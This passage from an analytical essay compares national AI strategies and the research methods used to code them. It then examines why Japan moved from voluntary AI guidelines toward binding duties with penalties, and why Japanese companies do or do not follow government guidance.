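Public opinion in Japan has also changed as use has spread. For each AI risk the ministry asked about in both surveys, more people called it a risk in 2026 than before. The share answering "don't know" fell from over 20% to between 10% and 13%, so part of the increase may come from people forming an opinion for the first time. The 2026 survey also included teenagers, which makes the comparison less exact.

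Japanese officials have begun to discuss the risks of heavy use. The minister's foreword to the white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書の公表にあたって* (2026), lists dependence among the dangers of AI, and a later chapter covers AI's effects on memory and thinking. China, where four in ten people call AI a friend, has gone further by regulating companion chatbots. Many Americans also use chatbots for company, but Congress has passed no comparable law, so widespread use does not guarantee regulation.

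Some risks reach people who never use AI, since anyone can see a fake video or lose data in an AI-assisted cyberattack. In all four countries, the most widely recognised risk was mistaking a realistic fake for the real thing, although the share of people who had used generative AI ranged from 59% to 94%. How a country uses AI should therefore matter more for risks such as dependence on chatbots or leaks at work than for cyberattacks or loss of control, where one country's systems can harm people in another.

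## What national AI strategies say

By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a national AI strategy, so researchers can use these documents to compare far more governments than they could with experiments or national surveys. If values decide which risks a government puts first, countries with similar values should write similar strategies. If political institutions matter more, democracies should write similar strategies even when their cultures differ.

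### How researchers turn documents into data

Many researchers code the strategies by hand. They draw up a list of themes, called a codebook, then read each strategy and record which themes it contains. A human reader can see that a promise to protect minorities from unfair algorithms is about discrimination, even if that word never appears. But the work is slow, and two readers may disagree.

Topic models use statistics instead. The most common type, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. Suppose a strategy is 70% about the economy and 30% about ethics, and that "trust" makes up 0.1% of the words in the economic topic and 2% in the ethical one. The expected share of "trust" in the strategy is 0.67% (0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 2%). The software starts with only the words and infers the topics that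 best account for them. Researchers choose the number of topics and name each one. LDA ignores word order, so it can barely distinguish a government that promises to require safety tests from one that promises not to.

Researchers can then use clustering to group similar strategies. They treat each strategy's scores on the themes as coordinates, and an algorithm groups strategies that lie close together. Most clustering algorithms produce groups even when countries differ only by degree, so a border between two clusters may not mark a sharp difference between countries.

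In 2023, the GMU AI Strategies project at George Mason University used LDA, a topic-modeling method, to analyze 213 documents from 54 countries. It found that governments combined similar elements in different proportions. More researchers now combine automated analysis with human reading, according to the literature review in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026).

### Divergence within convergence

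In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) coded 74 national strategies by hand. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and excluded any that were not public or not in English. They counted updated strategies separately, so some countries appear more than once.

They looked for goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it plans to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect). They recorded each theme as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and kept the passage that justified the decision. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the chance that two strategies picked at random would differ on that theme.

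| Theme | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Chance that two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 | 8% |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 | 15% |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 | 29% |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 33% |
| Human diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 | Up to 50% |
| Encourage public consultations | Approach | Fewer than 30 | Up to 48% |
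| Focus on laws and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 | Up to 48% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 43% |
| National security, law and order | Goal | 15 | 33% |

In AI policy, almost every government endorses ethics, but far fewer plan to consult the public or concentrate on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence within convergence", an idea they take from the political scientists Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner. In 2006 Howlett and Rayner found that European governments had adopted the same broad language about managing natural resources but put it into practice in different ways. Faveri and Bhasin warn that the pattern in AI policy could become "ethics washing", in which governments use ethical language without acting on it.

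The contrast is real, but the coding exaggerates it. "Ethical AI use" is a broad heading with ten narrower principles under it, including privacy, transparency and diversity, so it was bound to be more common than most of them. Human rights are also coded separately as a goal and as a principle, so a government that promised to respect them without making them a goal would not be among the 23.

Governments don't necessarily disagree about a topic just because few of their strategies mention it. The ambition to become an AI leader appears in 59 strategies and national security is missing from 59, so two governments are as likely to differ on one as on the other. Faveri and Bhasin nonetheless treat the first as an area of convergence and the second as one of divergence. Most governments apparently agree to keep national security out of these documents, perhaps because they have separate defence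 strategies.

The evidence that the strategies converged over time is weaker than the evidence that they are similar. The sample has three strategies from 2017, 18 from 2019 and five from 2022, so a theme can appear more or less often in a given year just because governments published more or fewer strategies. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that percentages, which would normally correct for this, mean little when a year has only three documents.

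The codebook is also too general to identify AI safety priorities. It has a code for labour market changes, but none for cyberattacks, misinformation or loss of control. "Ensure safety and security" is a single code, so it doesn't show which dangers a government had in mind.

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with three regional ones. African countries followed their regional strategy, the African Union's, most closely, possibly because governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. EU members largely shared the European Commission's economic and regulatory aims, but most gave less attention to diversity and inclusion than the Commission did. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared their regional strategy's broad commitments to ethics and democracy but varied in their practical goals, which suggests that governments with common values still have a lot of room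 to choose what to do.

In 2019, before most of these strategies existed, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found a similar pattern in a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84. The guidelines also differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered and how to apply it. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and every comprehensive national AI law.

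### Why Japan is in a group with Peru

*How countries write their AI futures*, published in the LSE Business Review in May 2026, is an analysis of 56 national strategies by Antoine and Chalmers, the founders of x.Machina, a website that maps AI policy. They scored each country's most recent strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They scored the meaning of the text instead of counting keywords, so two governments could come out as similar even if they used different words. Clustering then produced four groups.

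| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | Japan, China, India, Singapore, Estonia, Lithuania, Greece, Argentina, Peru |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Low-salience | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

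The countries in Japan's group all emphasise the economy and public services, without leaning strongly towards ethics and regulation. Culture does not easily explain this grouping. On Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scale, Singapore has the lowest score of all (8) and Greece the highest (100), yet their strategies have similar priorities. Political institutions don't explain it any better, because the group includes a one-party state, a federal democracy and several small parliamentary republics.

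The groups don't match Bradford's three models either. France and Germany are in one group, while Italy, Sweden and Denmark are in another with the United States. Antoine and Chalmers argue that the usual labels describe different things: "American innovation" is about what AI should deliver, and "European regulation" is about how to govern it. A country can have strong views on both. This is a fair criticism of using the three models to classify countries, but it doesn't refute Bradford, who was describing how governments regulate technology rather than what they write in their strategies.

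Japan and South Korea, the most-similar pair, are in different groups. South Korea's strategy leans more towards ethics and regulation, and its AI law includes fines, while Japan's does not. The other countries don't show the same match between strategy and law. France and Italy are in different groups although the EU's AI Act binds both. China is in the group without a strong lean towards regulation, yet it has regulated companion chatbots.

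Which group a country falls into also depends on the document researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025 and note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States elsewhere on their map.

### Do Western countries write different strategies?

Some researchers find cultural patterns in national AI strategies. *WEIRD AI*, a 2023 article from the American think tank Brookings, compared the strategies of 34 countries according to whether each country was Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD as a reminder that most participants in their experiments come from such societies, whose people are unusual by world standards.

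The researchers used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. For example, QCA might find that democracy goes with a detailed data policy only in countries that are also Western, while an ordinary regression might estimate how much democracy adds to a country's score. Japan and South Korea had all five traits except being Western, and formed their own combination. Both planned heavily for research and development but scored low on managing data, governing AI, and dealing with problems such as biased algorithms.

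The article concludes that Eastern countries concentrate on research and largely neglect guardrails, while Western countries do the opposite, but its results don't support the claim about Western countries. All 15 countries with the full set of WEIRD traits had well-developed research plans, as did Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania and Poland. The Western countries as a whole showed no clear pattern on algorithms and governance, and the researchers call the results "fragmented".

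The WEIRD categories also mix causes that need to be separated. Being Western is arguably a cultural trait, but being democratic is institutional, and being rich or industrialised is economic. If Japan differs from Germany, a researcher can attribute the difference to Japan not being Western, but "not Western" could mean almost anything, from Buddhism to geography.

A more basic problem is that several scores reversed when the same team scored the same 34 countries again in December 2023. In *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) checked whether each plan discussed particular components, such as privacy and security, and then assigned the country to the nearest cluster.

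| Country and theme | WEIRD comparison | Cluster analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, data management | Low | High |
| China, data management | Low | High |
| Russia, algorithmic management | Low | High |
| Russia, AI governance | Low | High |
| Japan, AI governance | Low | Low |
| China, algorithmic management | Low | Low |

National cultures did not change in those few months, so the method must account for much of the difference. It is therefore risky to base a theory about East and West on a few high or low scores. The researchers reported relatively few similarities between the plans of culturally similar countries. In the cluster analysis, the United States scored high on all six measures, while Canada, its culturally similar neighbour, scored low on all six.

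The same three researchers, Denford, Dawson and Desouza, found more support for culture's influence when they used Hofstede's scores. In *National AI Strategic Plans for the Public versus Private Sectors* (2024), they applied qualitative comparative analysis to 34 countries and found that governments wrote plans consistent with their national cultures. More detailed plans were associated with collectivism and with a stronger focus on tasks than on people. One possible reason is that governments in collectivist countries play a larger role in directing the economy, but that would make culture hard to distinguish from institutions.

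Their later study of 33 countries is more cautious about how far culture shapes strategies. *The hidden driver of AI success*, the researchers' summary on the Queensland University of Technology website, reports that culture predicts a country's readiness for AI much better than its strategy does. Culture "only loosely informs" the strategy itself; imitation, political cycles and comparisons with other countries influence it more.

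The study also found that half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered only in combination with others, and that different combinations could lead to the same result. In Italy, for example, high uncertainty avoidance together with low indulgence (a measure of how freely people in a society enjoy themselves) went with poor research performance. Considering traits together is more realistic than treating each one separately. But six traits, each high or low, make 64 combinations, almost twice the number of countries in the study, so many combinations have no country. An explanation that fits only Italy is also difficult to test.

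### Readiness is not a safety priority

The clearest statistical link between culture and AI policy concerns readiness. *The association between national culture and AI readiness* (Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues, 2026) compares Hofstede's six culture scores for 61 countries with the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. The index combines 40 indicators of how prepared a government is to use AI in public services, covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

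Readiness was higher in countries that scored high on individualism (a correlation of 0.55) and on long-term orientation, meaning patience and planning for the future (0.47). It was lower in countries that were more accepting of hierarchy (−0.38) and in those more averse to uncertainty (−0.31). Only individualism and long-term orientation remained statistically significant when all six dimensions were included in one regression. Together, the six accounted for 55% of the variation in readiness between countries.

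Much of this may reflect wealth, which is correlated with individualism and also pays for data centres and engineers. Komatsu and colleagues did not control for income, education or digital infrastructure, and they recommend that future studies do so. Until a study does, the 55% is better read as the most that Hofstede's scores could explain in this sample than as the effect of culture.

The regression also does poorly on the report's main comparison. It uses Hofstede's scores to predict a readiness of about 72 for the United States and 69 for Japan, but the actual figures are 87 and 76. Culture therefore accounts for only about 3 of the 11 points between them. Those 3 points also depend on the old individualism scores, which put the United States 45 points ahead. If the two countries were equally individualist, as newer research suggests they nearly are, the equation would put Japan about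 7 points ahead in readiness. Researchers would have to re-estimate the equation with new scores for every country to know whether the link still holds.

Even a strong link would not explain which risks a country puts first. A government can be ready to use AI in tax offices and hospitals without having decided whether cyberattacks matter more than discrimination. The United States ranks first on the index but has no comprehensive national AI law.

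The findings on culture seem to conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Denford and colleagues linked collectivism to detailed plans, and Komatsu and colleagues linked individualism to readiness. Both could be right, since a country can write a detailed plan without having the means to carry it out.

| Study | Countries | What it measures | Why it isn't a safety priority |
|---|---|---|---|
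| Antoine and Chalmers | 56 | Balance of eight themes in a strategy | No theme is a specific risk |
| Brookings | 34 | How developed six parts of a plan are | A plan can be detailed on every subject |
| Denford and colleagues (2024) | 34 | How detailed a plan is | Detail doesn't rank risks |
| Komatsu and colleagues | 61 | Capacity to use AI in public services | Ability to use AI is not concern about it |

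### Borrowed words

Governments read one another's strategies before they write their own. The consultants Ghi and Srivastava, for example, describe how they compared ten countries' policies for the government of Singapore. If a ministry copies a paragraph about trustworthy AI from a foreign document, the paragraph reflects what was fashionable when officials wrote it, and perhaps little of the country's own values.

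Governments borrow text from earlier documents, which makes the wording of their AI strategies a poor test of culture's influence. Two strategies can look alike even though the societies behind them disagree, so similar wording doesn't show that culture is unimportant. Nor can researchers infer that culture matters when culturally similar neighbours publish similar strategies, because one may have copied the other (Galton's problem). They could reduce both difficulties by tracing which passages came from earlier documents and analysing only what each government added or removed.

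The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an English version of a Chinese strategy may seem to be about accidents or threats to the state, depending on the translator. Faveri and Bhasin used only English texts, so they didn't have to translate any themselves, but a government may write its English version partly for foreign investors and diplomats. Using only English texts also excluded strategies available only in other languages, including Spanish and Indonesian.

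### From strategies to budgets and rules

Government spending can reveal priorities that are missing from a strategy's list of target industries. None of the 34 national plans that Denford and colleagues clustered, including the American one, named defence among the industries where the government wanted to promote AI. Yet the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85% of federal AI spending in 2022.

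Governments can also change a strategy quickly. After scoring low in 2023, Canada launched a new strategy in June 2026. Its pillars, as listed in *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, begin with protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy. Canada may or may not follow the strategy with money or binding rules.

A better codebook would record what a government commits to doing. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, draw on an analysis of 117 policy documents that separates six kinds of commitment. A government can aspire to something, monitor it, make it easier, fund it, restrict it or require it. With these categories, a government's hope for safe AI would no longer be coded the same way as its order that companies test their models.

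Liu and Turobov's report is about the materials, equipment and services that AI depends on, but its findings can also be used to test the market explanation. If domestic companies dictated policy, governments should write mainly about what those companies produce. Japan seems to fit, because its policies emphasise equipment and Japanese companies are among the world's leading makers of chipmaking machines. But Liu and Turobov found that in some other countries, the policies and the country's industrial positions were "two different lists". About a third of the 137 parts of the supply chain did not appear in any of the documents. Business influence may still be strong, since a company can seek a tax break or a weaker rule without having its products mentioned in a national strategy.

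Language models now make it practical to code documents for specific risks. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tried this on more than 950 laws, standards and other documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has since applied the method to a collection from March 2026. The results come closer to measuring safety priorities than a general score for ethics or readiness does. But the collection is heavily weighted towards American documents, and a risk that many documents mention may not be the one officials would deal with first. A stronger test would take the risks each government emphasised in its strategy and check a few years later which ones it had backed with a budget, a regulator or penalties.

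## Japan: social harmony, administrative guidance and economic need

Japan proposed its first AI principles in 2016, which leaves ten years of promises to compare with what its government later did. For most of that time the government relied on soft law. Many writers attribute this to Japanese culture, especially the value people place on harmony and their respect for authority. They often treat two claims as one: that culture led Japan to choose soft law, and that culture makes companies obey it. Either could be true without the other. Companies might follow guidelines out of habit even if the government chose them for economic reasons, or ignore guidelines that it chose for the sake of harmony.

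### From principles to penalties

Japan proposed eight principles for AI developers when it hosted the G7 group of rich democracies in 2016, as *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* recounts (Yoshinaga, 2025). The principles covered safety, security, ethics, accountability, privacy, transparency, help for users and controllability. The minister who put them forward, Sanae Takaichi, is now prime minister. Guidelines published in 2017 asked developers to pay attention to whether people could control their systems, so Japanese officials were thinking about loss of control more than five years before ChatGPT came out.

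The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Cabinet Office published in 2019, left controllability off the main list. They cover human rights, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. They belong to a wider vision called Society 5.0 (the successor to hunting, farming, industrial and information societies), in which digital technology brings economic growth and helps with social problems such as a shrinking workforce.

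Two ministries turned the principles into advice for companies. In April 2024 they merged three earlier sets of guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which contain ten principles, with checklists and case studies. Companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines. As Inoue and Kamata explain in *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* (2025), the guidelines ask senior managers to take responsibility for AI as they would for cybersecurity.

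Japan took the same approach abroad. When it hosted the G7 again in 2023, it launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. By October 2025, 58 countries and regions had joined the process's group of supporters.

In February 2024 a team from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) broke with this pattern. It outlined a bill that would have made developers of advanced AI notify the government and report to it. In May a Cabinet Office paper also recommended rules for large models. But by February 2025 a government study group had rejected the idea and proposed a law without sanctions, as Hiroki Habuka describes in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is an American think tank.)

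That proposal became the AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025. Part of it took effect on 4 June, when the government promulgated it, and the rest on 1 September, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The September provisions set up the AI Strategy Headquarters, which includes every cabinet minister, with the prime minister as chair. Article 16 lets the government gather information about AI, analyse cases where its improper use has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance.

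The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and was revising it six months later. The draft revision warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On 10 July 2026 Takaichi said that the government needed to be able to evaluate high-performance AI itself. She promised a review of the AI law and a stronger AI Safety Institute, the official body that tests models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). A working group began the legal review on 28 October and within three weeks had outlined binding duties backed by penalties.

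### Which risks Japan acts on

Japan already deals with many AI risks through older laws, or through official advice on how those laws apply.

| Risk | Main response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 2024 advice on when AI training and output break copyright law | Guidance on a binding law |
| Misuse of personal data | Formal warning to OpenAI in June 2023 | Non-binding warning under a binding law |
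| Fraud and false information after disasters | Measures aimed at online platforms; support for tools that detect AI-generated content | Mostly outside AI law |
| Accidents with self-driving vehicles | Conditions for driving without a human at the wheel | Binding |
| Disruption by high-speed trading algorithms | Registration and risk management duties for traders | Binding |
| Leaks of government data to China | 2025 advice to ministries on using the Chinese model DeepSeek | Guidance |
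| Cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected AI behaviour | Duties for providers of powerful AI | Draft law with penalties |

Several of these laws also make AI easier to build or use. The Copyright Act generally lets companies train AI on other people's work without permission, as long as they don't aim to reproduce its creative expression. The Road Traffic Act made driverless vehicles legal, subject to safety conditions. The number of Japanese laws that touch on AI is therefore a poor measure of how worried the government is.

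Official strategies put even less emphasis on domestic dangers. Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University, in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, notes that their chapters on AI risk begin with Japan's "international contribution". He concludes that the government cared more about making its rules compatible with other countries' than about reducing risks at home.

The 2026 draft is much clearer about priorities. Officials classified AI systems by whether they exceed a certain level of performance, and risks by whether they are "specific". They saw a strong need for hard law only where a high-performance system poses a specific risk. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases, including biased hiring software, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). New rules would cover a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

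Risks outside that combination mostly get further study. The government plans to survey companies and workers by March 2027 about AI's effects on jobs. 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026) reports that a separate expert group met three times between August and October 2026 to revise the list of risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. It adds that the group's organisers kept their briefing papers private.

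### The cultural case

Yoshinaga argues that *wa*, the traditional Japanese value of harmony, still guides the country's AI policy. She associates it with cooperation, coordination and mutual respect. She sees it in the consultation between Japan's government and industry, and in the Hiroshima AI Process, which welcomed countries outside the G7 and let each keep its own style of regulation.

Ichikawa offers a different cultural argument, about fear. He separates the harms that any new technology can cause, such as accidents and violations of rights, from anxiety that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might one day threaten human survival. His argument then has three steps:

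1. Japanese people are less anxious about AGI than Westerners, because of their religious background and the way their popular culture portrays machines.
2. There is therefore little demand in Japan for precautionary rules that apply to AI in every industry.
3. Without that demand, the government can rely on voluntary guidelines.

Both writers know the system well, but both have ties to the government. Yoshinaga helped the economy ministry draft its AI guidelines, and the Japanese government supported the publication of Ichikawa's paper.

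*Wa* could justify almost any policy. People who value harmony might like guidelines because nobody has to fight over them, or binding rules because they settle disputes in advance. Japanese law requires high-speed traders, who live in the same culture as AI developers, to register and manage their risks. The Hiroshima AI Process doesn't need a cultural explanation either. Ichikawa himself says Japan can't set world standards through the size of its AI industry, as the United States can, or through regulation, as the EU can. It gains from loose common principles that connect other countries' systems. A G7 agreement also had to be loose enough for both the United States and the EU to accept.

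Ichikawa's argument is easier to test. Its first step lacks good evidence, since surveys rarely ask about AGI, and religion has been a poor predictor of how Japanese people treat robots. General worry about AI isn't low on every measure either. In explaining the AI law, the Cabinet Office mentions that many citizens feel anxious about AI's risks. That doesn't refute Ichikawa, because people can fear fraud without fearing extinction, but it means officials don't see the public as relaxed.

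The second step fits the years up to 2023 better than those since. Ichikawa writes that there is almost no discussion in Japan of strong precautionary rules across industries, yet he also describes the LDP's 2024 outline. He argues that the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble around the world. That is a reasonable reading, and the outline was fairly mild. But the outline also shows that Japanese politicians may propose binding rules for reasons unrelated to public fear.

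By November 2026 the Japanese government was proposing duties for AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. This danger resembles the one Japanese people supposedly don't worry about. Perhaps officials now worry about it and the public still doesn't. In that case, low public anxiety would not determine what the government does.

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI, while Japan has no such general duty. In CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka suggests that this difference is also cultural. In his view, Europeans may treat AI strictly as a tool, whereas the Japanese are more open to a "horizontal relationship" between humans and AI. But Japan named its principles "human-centric", and its people were the least likely of four nationalities to call AI a friend.

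The same paper contains a more convincing explanation. Since 2021 the government has been removing old rules that required a person to inspect something by eye or be present on site, because they stopped companies from using digital technology. By the end of May 2025 it had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 rules it had targeted. Having removed so many requirements for human inspectors, the government has a practical reason not to require human overseers for AI.

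### Why Japan chose soft law

In the preface to the AI Guidelines for Business, Yoshinaga finds three reasons the government gives for preferring guidelines: Japan needs AI to cope with its labour shortage, laws take too long to keep up with the technology, and detailed rules could stifle innovation. None of these reasons involves harmony or low anxiety. Officials may leave culture out because they take it for granted, but their stated reasons explain a good deal of their preference for guidelines.

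Japan expects to be short of almost 800,000 IT professionals by 2030, according to Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy*, and AI offers politicians a way to raise productivity without arguing about immigration. The labour shortage was still a concern on 22 October 2026, when the chief cabinet secretary told ministers to press on with revising the AI law and asked for a plan to spread AI quickly and ease the shortage, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026).

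It is less clear that light regulation gets AI to the places that need workers. A July 2025 survey of 96,156 employed people found that 46.8% of those in information and communications had generative AI in use or on trial at their workplaces, compared with 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in transport and 8.9% in health and care (日本時事新聞, *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会*, 2026). The last three industries have some of the worst labour shortages, and no AI law with penalties was holding them back. Even if the belief that light regulation helps them turns out to be wrong, it can still drive policy.

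The argument about speed is stronger. Ministries updated the AI Guidelines for Business twice in their first year, whereas parliament has yet to receive a bill to amend the 2025 law. Guidelines also need less expertise to produce and enforce. According to Ichikawa, only two ministries know much about AI, and the Cabinet Office depends on staff borrowed from them for short periods. Because Japanese civil servants usually stay for life, the government can't easily hire specialists from companies.

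Yoshinaga made a cultural argument about innovation, telling Transformer that mistakes are shameful in Japan, so companies would not try anything new if they faced hard laws from the start. This may be true, but Japan also scores high on uncertainty avoidance, which is supposed to make a society want clear rules early. Members of the 2026 working group similarly warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a law covered them. Vague rules can frighten a cautious company as much as strict ones, so corporate caution doesn't clearly favour soft law.

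Ichikawa also says that precautionary rules are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system. Lawyers at the Cabinet Legislation Bureau check every cabinet bill and expect the ministry to point to facts that make a new law necessary, which is difficult when the danger lies in the future. Article 16 of the 2025 law shows the effect, since it allows the government to analyse cases in which harm to people's rights has already happened. Members of the working group asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely.

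By November 2026 they could cite facts, including a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their outline would let officials collect information when serious harm has happened or might happen, but only for risks that existing law can't handle. The legal obstacle therefore seems to have delayed and narrowed precautionary rules without preventing them. This obstacle is institutional, though a cultural theorist might ask why Japan built a system that demands so much proof.

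Another economic motive is the digital trade deficit, the gap between what Japan pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from selling its own. It exceeded 6 trillion yen (about $40 billion) in 2024. The deficit gives the government a reason to regulate Japanese developers lightly, but it doesn't obviously explain why the 2025 law was equally gentle with American ones. It explains later plans better. Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reports that Japan's revised security documents will call for less reliance on foreign AI and for technology that makes the country indispensable to others.

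None of this explains why Japan changed its mind twice in under three years.

| Date | Plan for advanced AI | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| February–May 2024 | Binding duties for developers | The EU and the United States seemed about to regulate |
| February 2025 | Voluntary cooperation | Trump had repealed the American order on AI; the LDP had lost its majority |
| November 2026 | Binding duties with penalties | AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen; some companies had refused to cooperate |

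Habuka attributes the retreat of 2025 partly to Trump's return and partly to the election of October 2024, when the LDP lost its lower house majority and could no longer pass ambitious bills easily. The timing fits the electoral explanation, since the party won back a large majority in February 2026 and the government was drafting penalties before the end of that year. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because Habuka doesn't show that opposition parties would have blocked stricter rules in 2025, and cyberattacks might have prompted the new bill whatever the size of the majority.

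American policy better explains the first reversal, since Japan prepared binding rules when its allies seemed likely to adopt them and dropped them when Washington did. It can't explain the second, because Congress still hadn't passed a comparable law. Culture changes too slowly to explain either reversal, and could at most explain what stayed the same throughout. Even in 2026, the working group wrote that regulating the development or use of AI as such would be inappropriate, and that Japan should go on promoting the technology. Culture may partly explain that preference, but so may the labour shortage, which has lasted just as long.

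### Why companies follow guidance

The claim that Japanese companies obey soft law has a long history. Through administrative guidance, or *gyōsei shidō*, ministries steer companies with advice they can't legally enforce. Yoshinaga describes several pressures that could make such advice on AI effective.

Ministries invite leading companies to join the commissions that write guidelines, and a company that has helped to write a guideline finds it awkward to ignore. The 2026 working group consists of three professors, two lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. It also heard from six AI companies, three Japanese and three American. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group's outline protects trade secrets, avoids duplicate reports and covers foreign suppliers, each of which at least one of the companies had requested. Companies have less reason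 to resist a rule that contains their own ideas, though this doesn't prove that their requests shaped the outline.

A company that breaks a published guideline risks its reputation. Japanese news outlets expect the government to name businesses responsible for serious infringements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Public anger can also force a product's withdrawal without government action. In 2024, after a backlash, a student withdrew an app that claimed to identify autism from photographs. Transformer presents this as an example of social sanction, but a student is much easier to shame than a large company.

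A company that ignores Japan's voluntary AI principles may also lose government business. Since May 2025, guidelines for government purchases of generative AI have applied the principles in the AI Guidelines for Business to contracts. For companies that sell to the government, these principles therefore work much like binding conditions.

Finally, companies have a reason to follow guidance because they know that disobedience may bring stricter rules. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, told parliament in early 2025 that the planned law would let the government start with administrative guidance and take stronger measures if guidance wasn't enough. But each company may hope that the others will comply enough to prevent those measures.

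These pressures are plausible, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Yoshinaga writes that many technology companies were already following the earlier guidelines, but gives no figure. In the available survey data, Japanese managers were about half as likely as American ones to say that experts at their company review AI products before launch. Japanese companies sell less AI to the public, which may explain part of the gap, but if guidelines were unusually powerful in Japan, such reviews ought to be more common there.

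### Habit or leverage?

The best-known case in the history of administrative guidance suggests that Japanese companies complied because ministries could penalize them, not out of a cultural respect for authority. In 1965 the trade ministry advised the steelmaker Sumitomo Metal to cut production, and Sumitomo refused. It gave in only after the ministry threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal.

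Japan's institutions limit administrative guidance as well as support it. The country has since given up most of those import controls. Since 1994 the Administrative Procedure Act has also forbidden officials to treat anyone worse for declining to follow guidance, so ministries can't openly punish a company that turns down their advice. They can still set conditions for their own contracts and propose new laws.

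In 1978 the legal scholar John Haley questioned the belief that Japanese people avoid lawsuits because they value harmony, noting that Japan had few judges and lawyers, that cases took years and that courts could offer only limited remedies. People may settle quietly because suing takes too long and achieves too little. A company may likewise accept a ministry's advice because it will need something from the same officials later.

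Culture probably still has some effect. Public shaming only works if customers, employees or other companies care about the offence, and the law can't make them care. But shaming doesn't always work in Japan. In April 2020 the Osaka government named pachinko parlours that had ignored its request to close during the pandemic, and customers queued outside some of them. Most businesses had complied without fines, which supports the cultural account, but in February 2021 parliament added fines for those that disobeyed closure orders.

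### When companies refused

AI policy has now reached a similar point. On 18 November 2026 the working group disclosed that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. Yoshinaga had published her account of why soft law works in Japan a year earlier. The group didn't name the companies or say what the inquiries were about, so the public can't tell whether the companies were Japanese or foreign, or how many others had complied. At the group's first meeting, a member had said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others.

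In early 2025 Habuka had warned of an incentive that could produce this result. If companies are criticized for the information they hand over, while those that refuse escape attention, companies are better off refusing. A culture of compliance might keep them cooperating for a while, but each refusal that goes unpunished makes the next one easier.

The refusals show that guidance is not enough for every company in Japan, which Yoshinaga never claimed it was. She wrote that her model depended on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government might need stronger measures if these failed. She also suggested reviving controllability, a 2016 principle that later documents had dropped. The new bill can therefore be seen as carrying out the threat of stricter rules, but it also shows that the threat alone had not persuaded every company.

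Foreign companies are the hardest test of the cultural explanation, because most of their managers and engineers did not grow up with *wa*. Yoshinaga argues that they could still face restrictions on their operations or tighter oversight. Transformer suggests that a company such as OpenAI will have to respect Japanese expectations if it wants Japanese customers. In both accounts, the pressure depends on access to the Japanese market, whether or not the company shares Japanese values.

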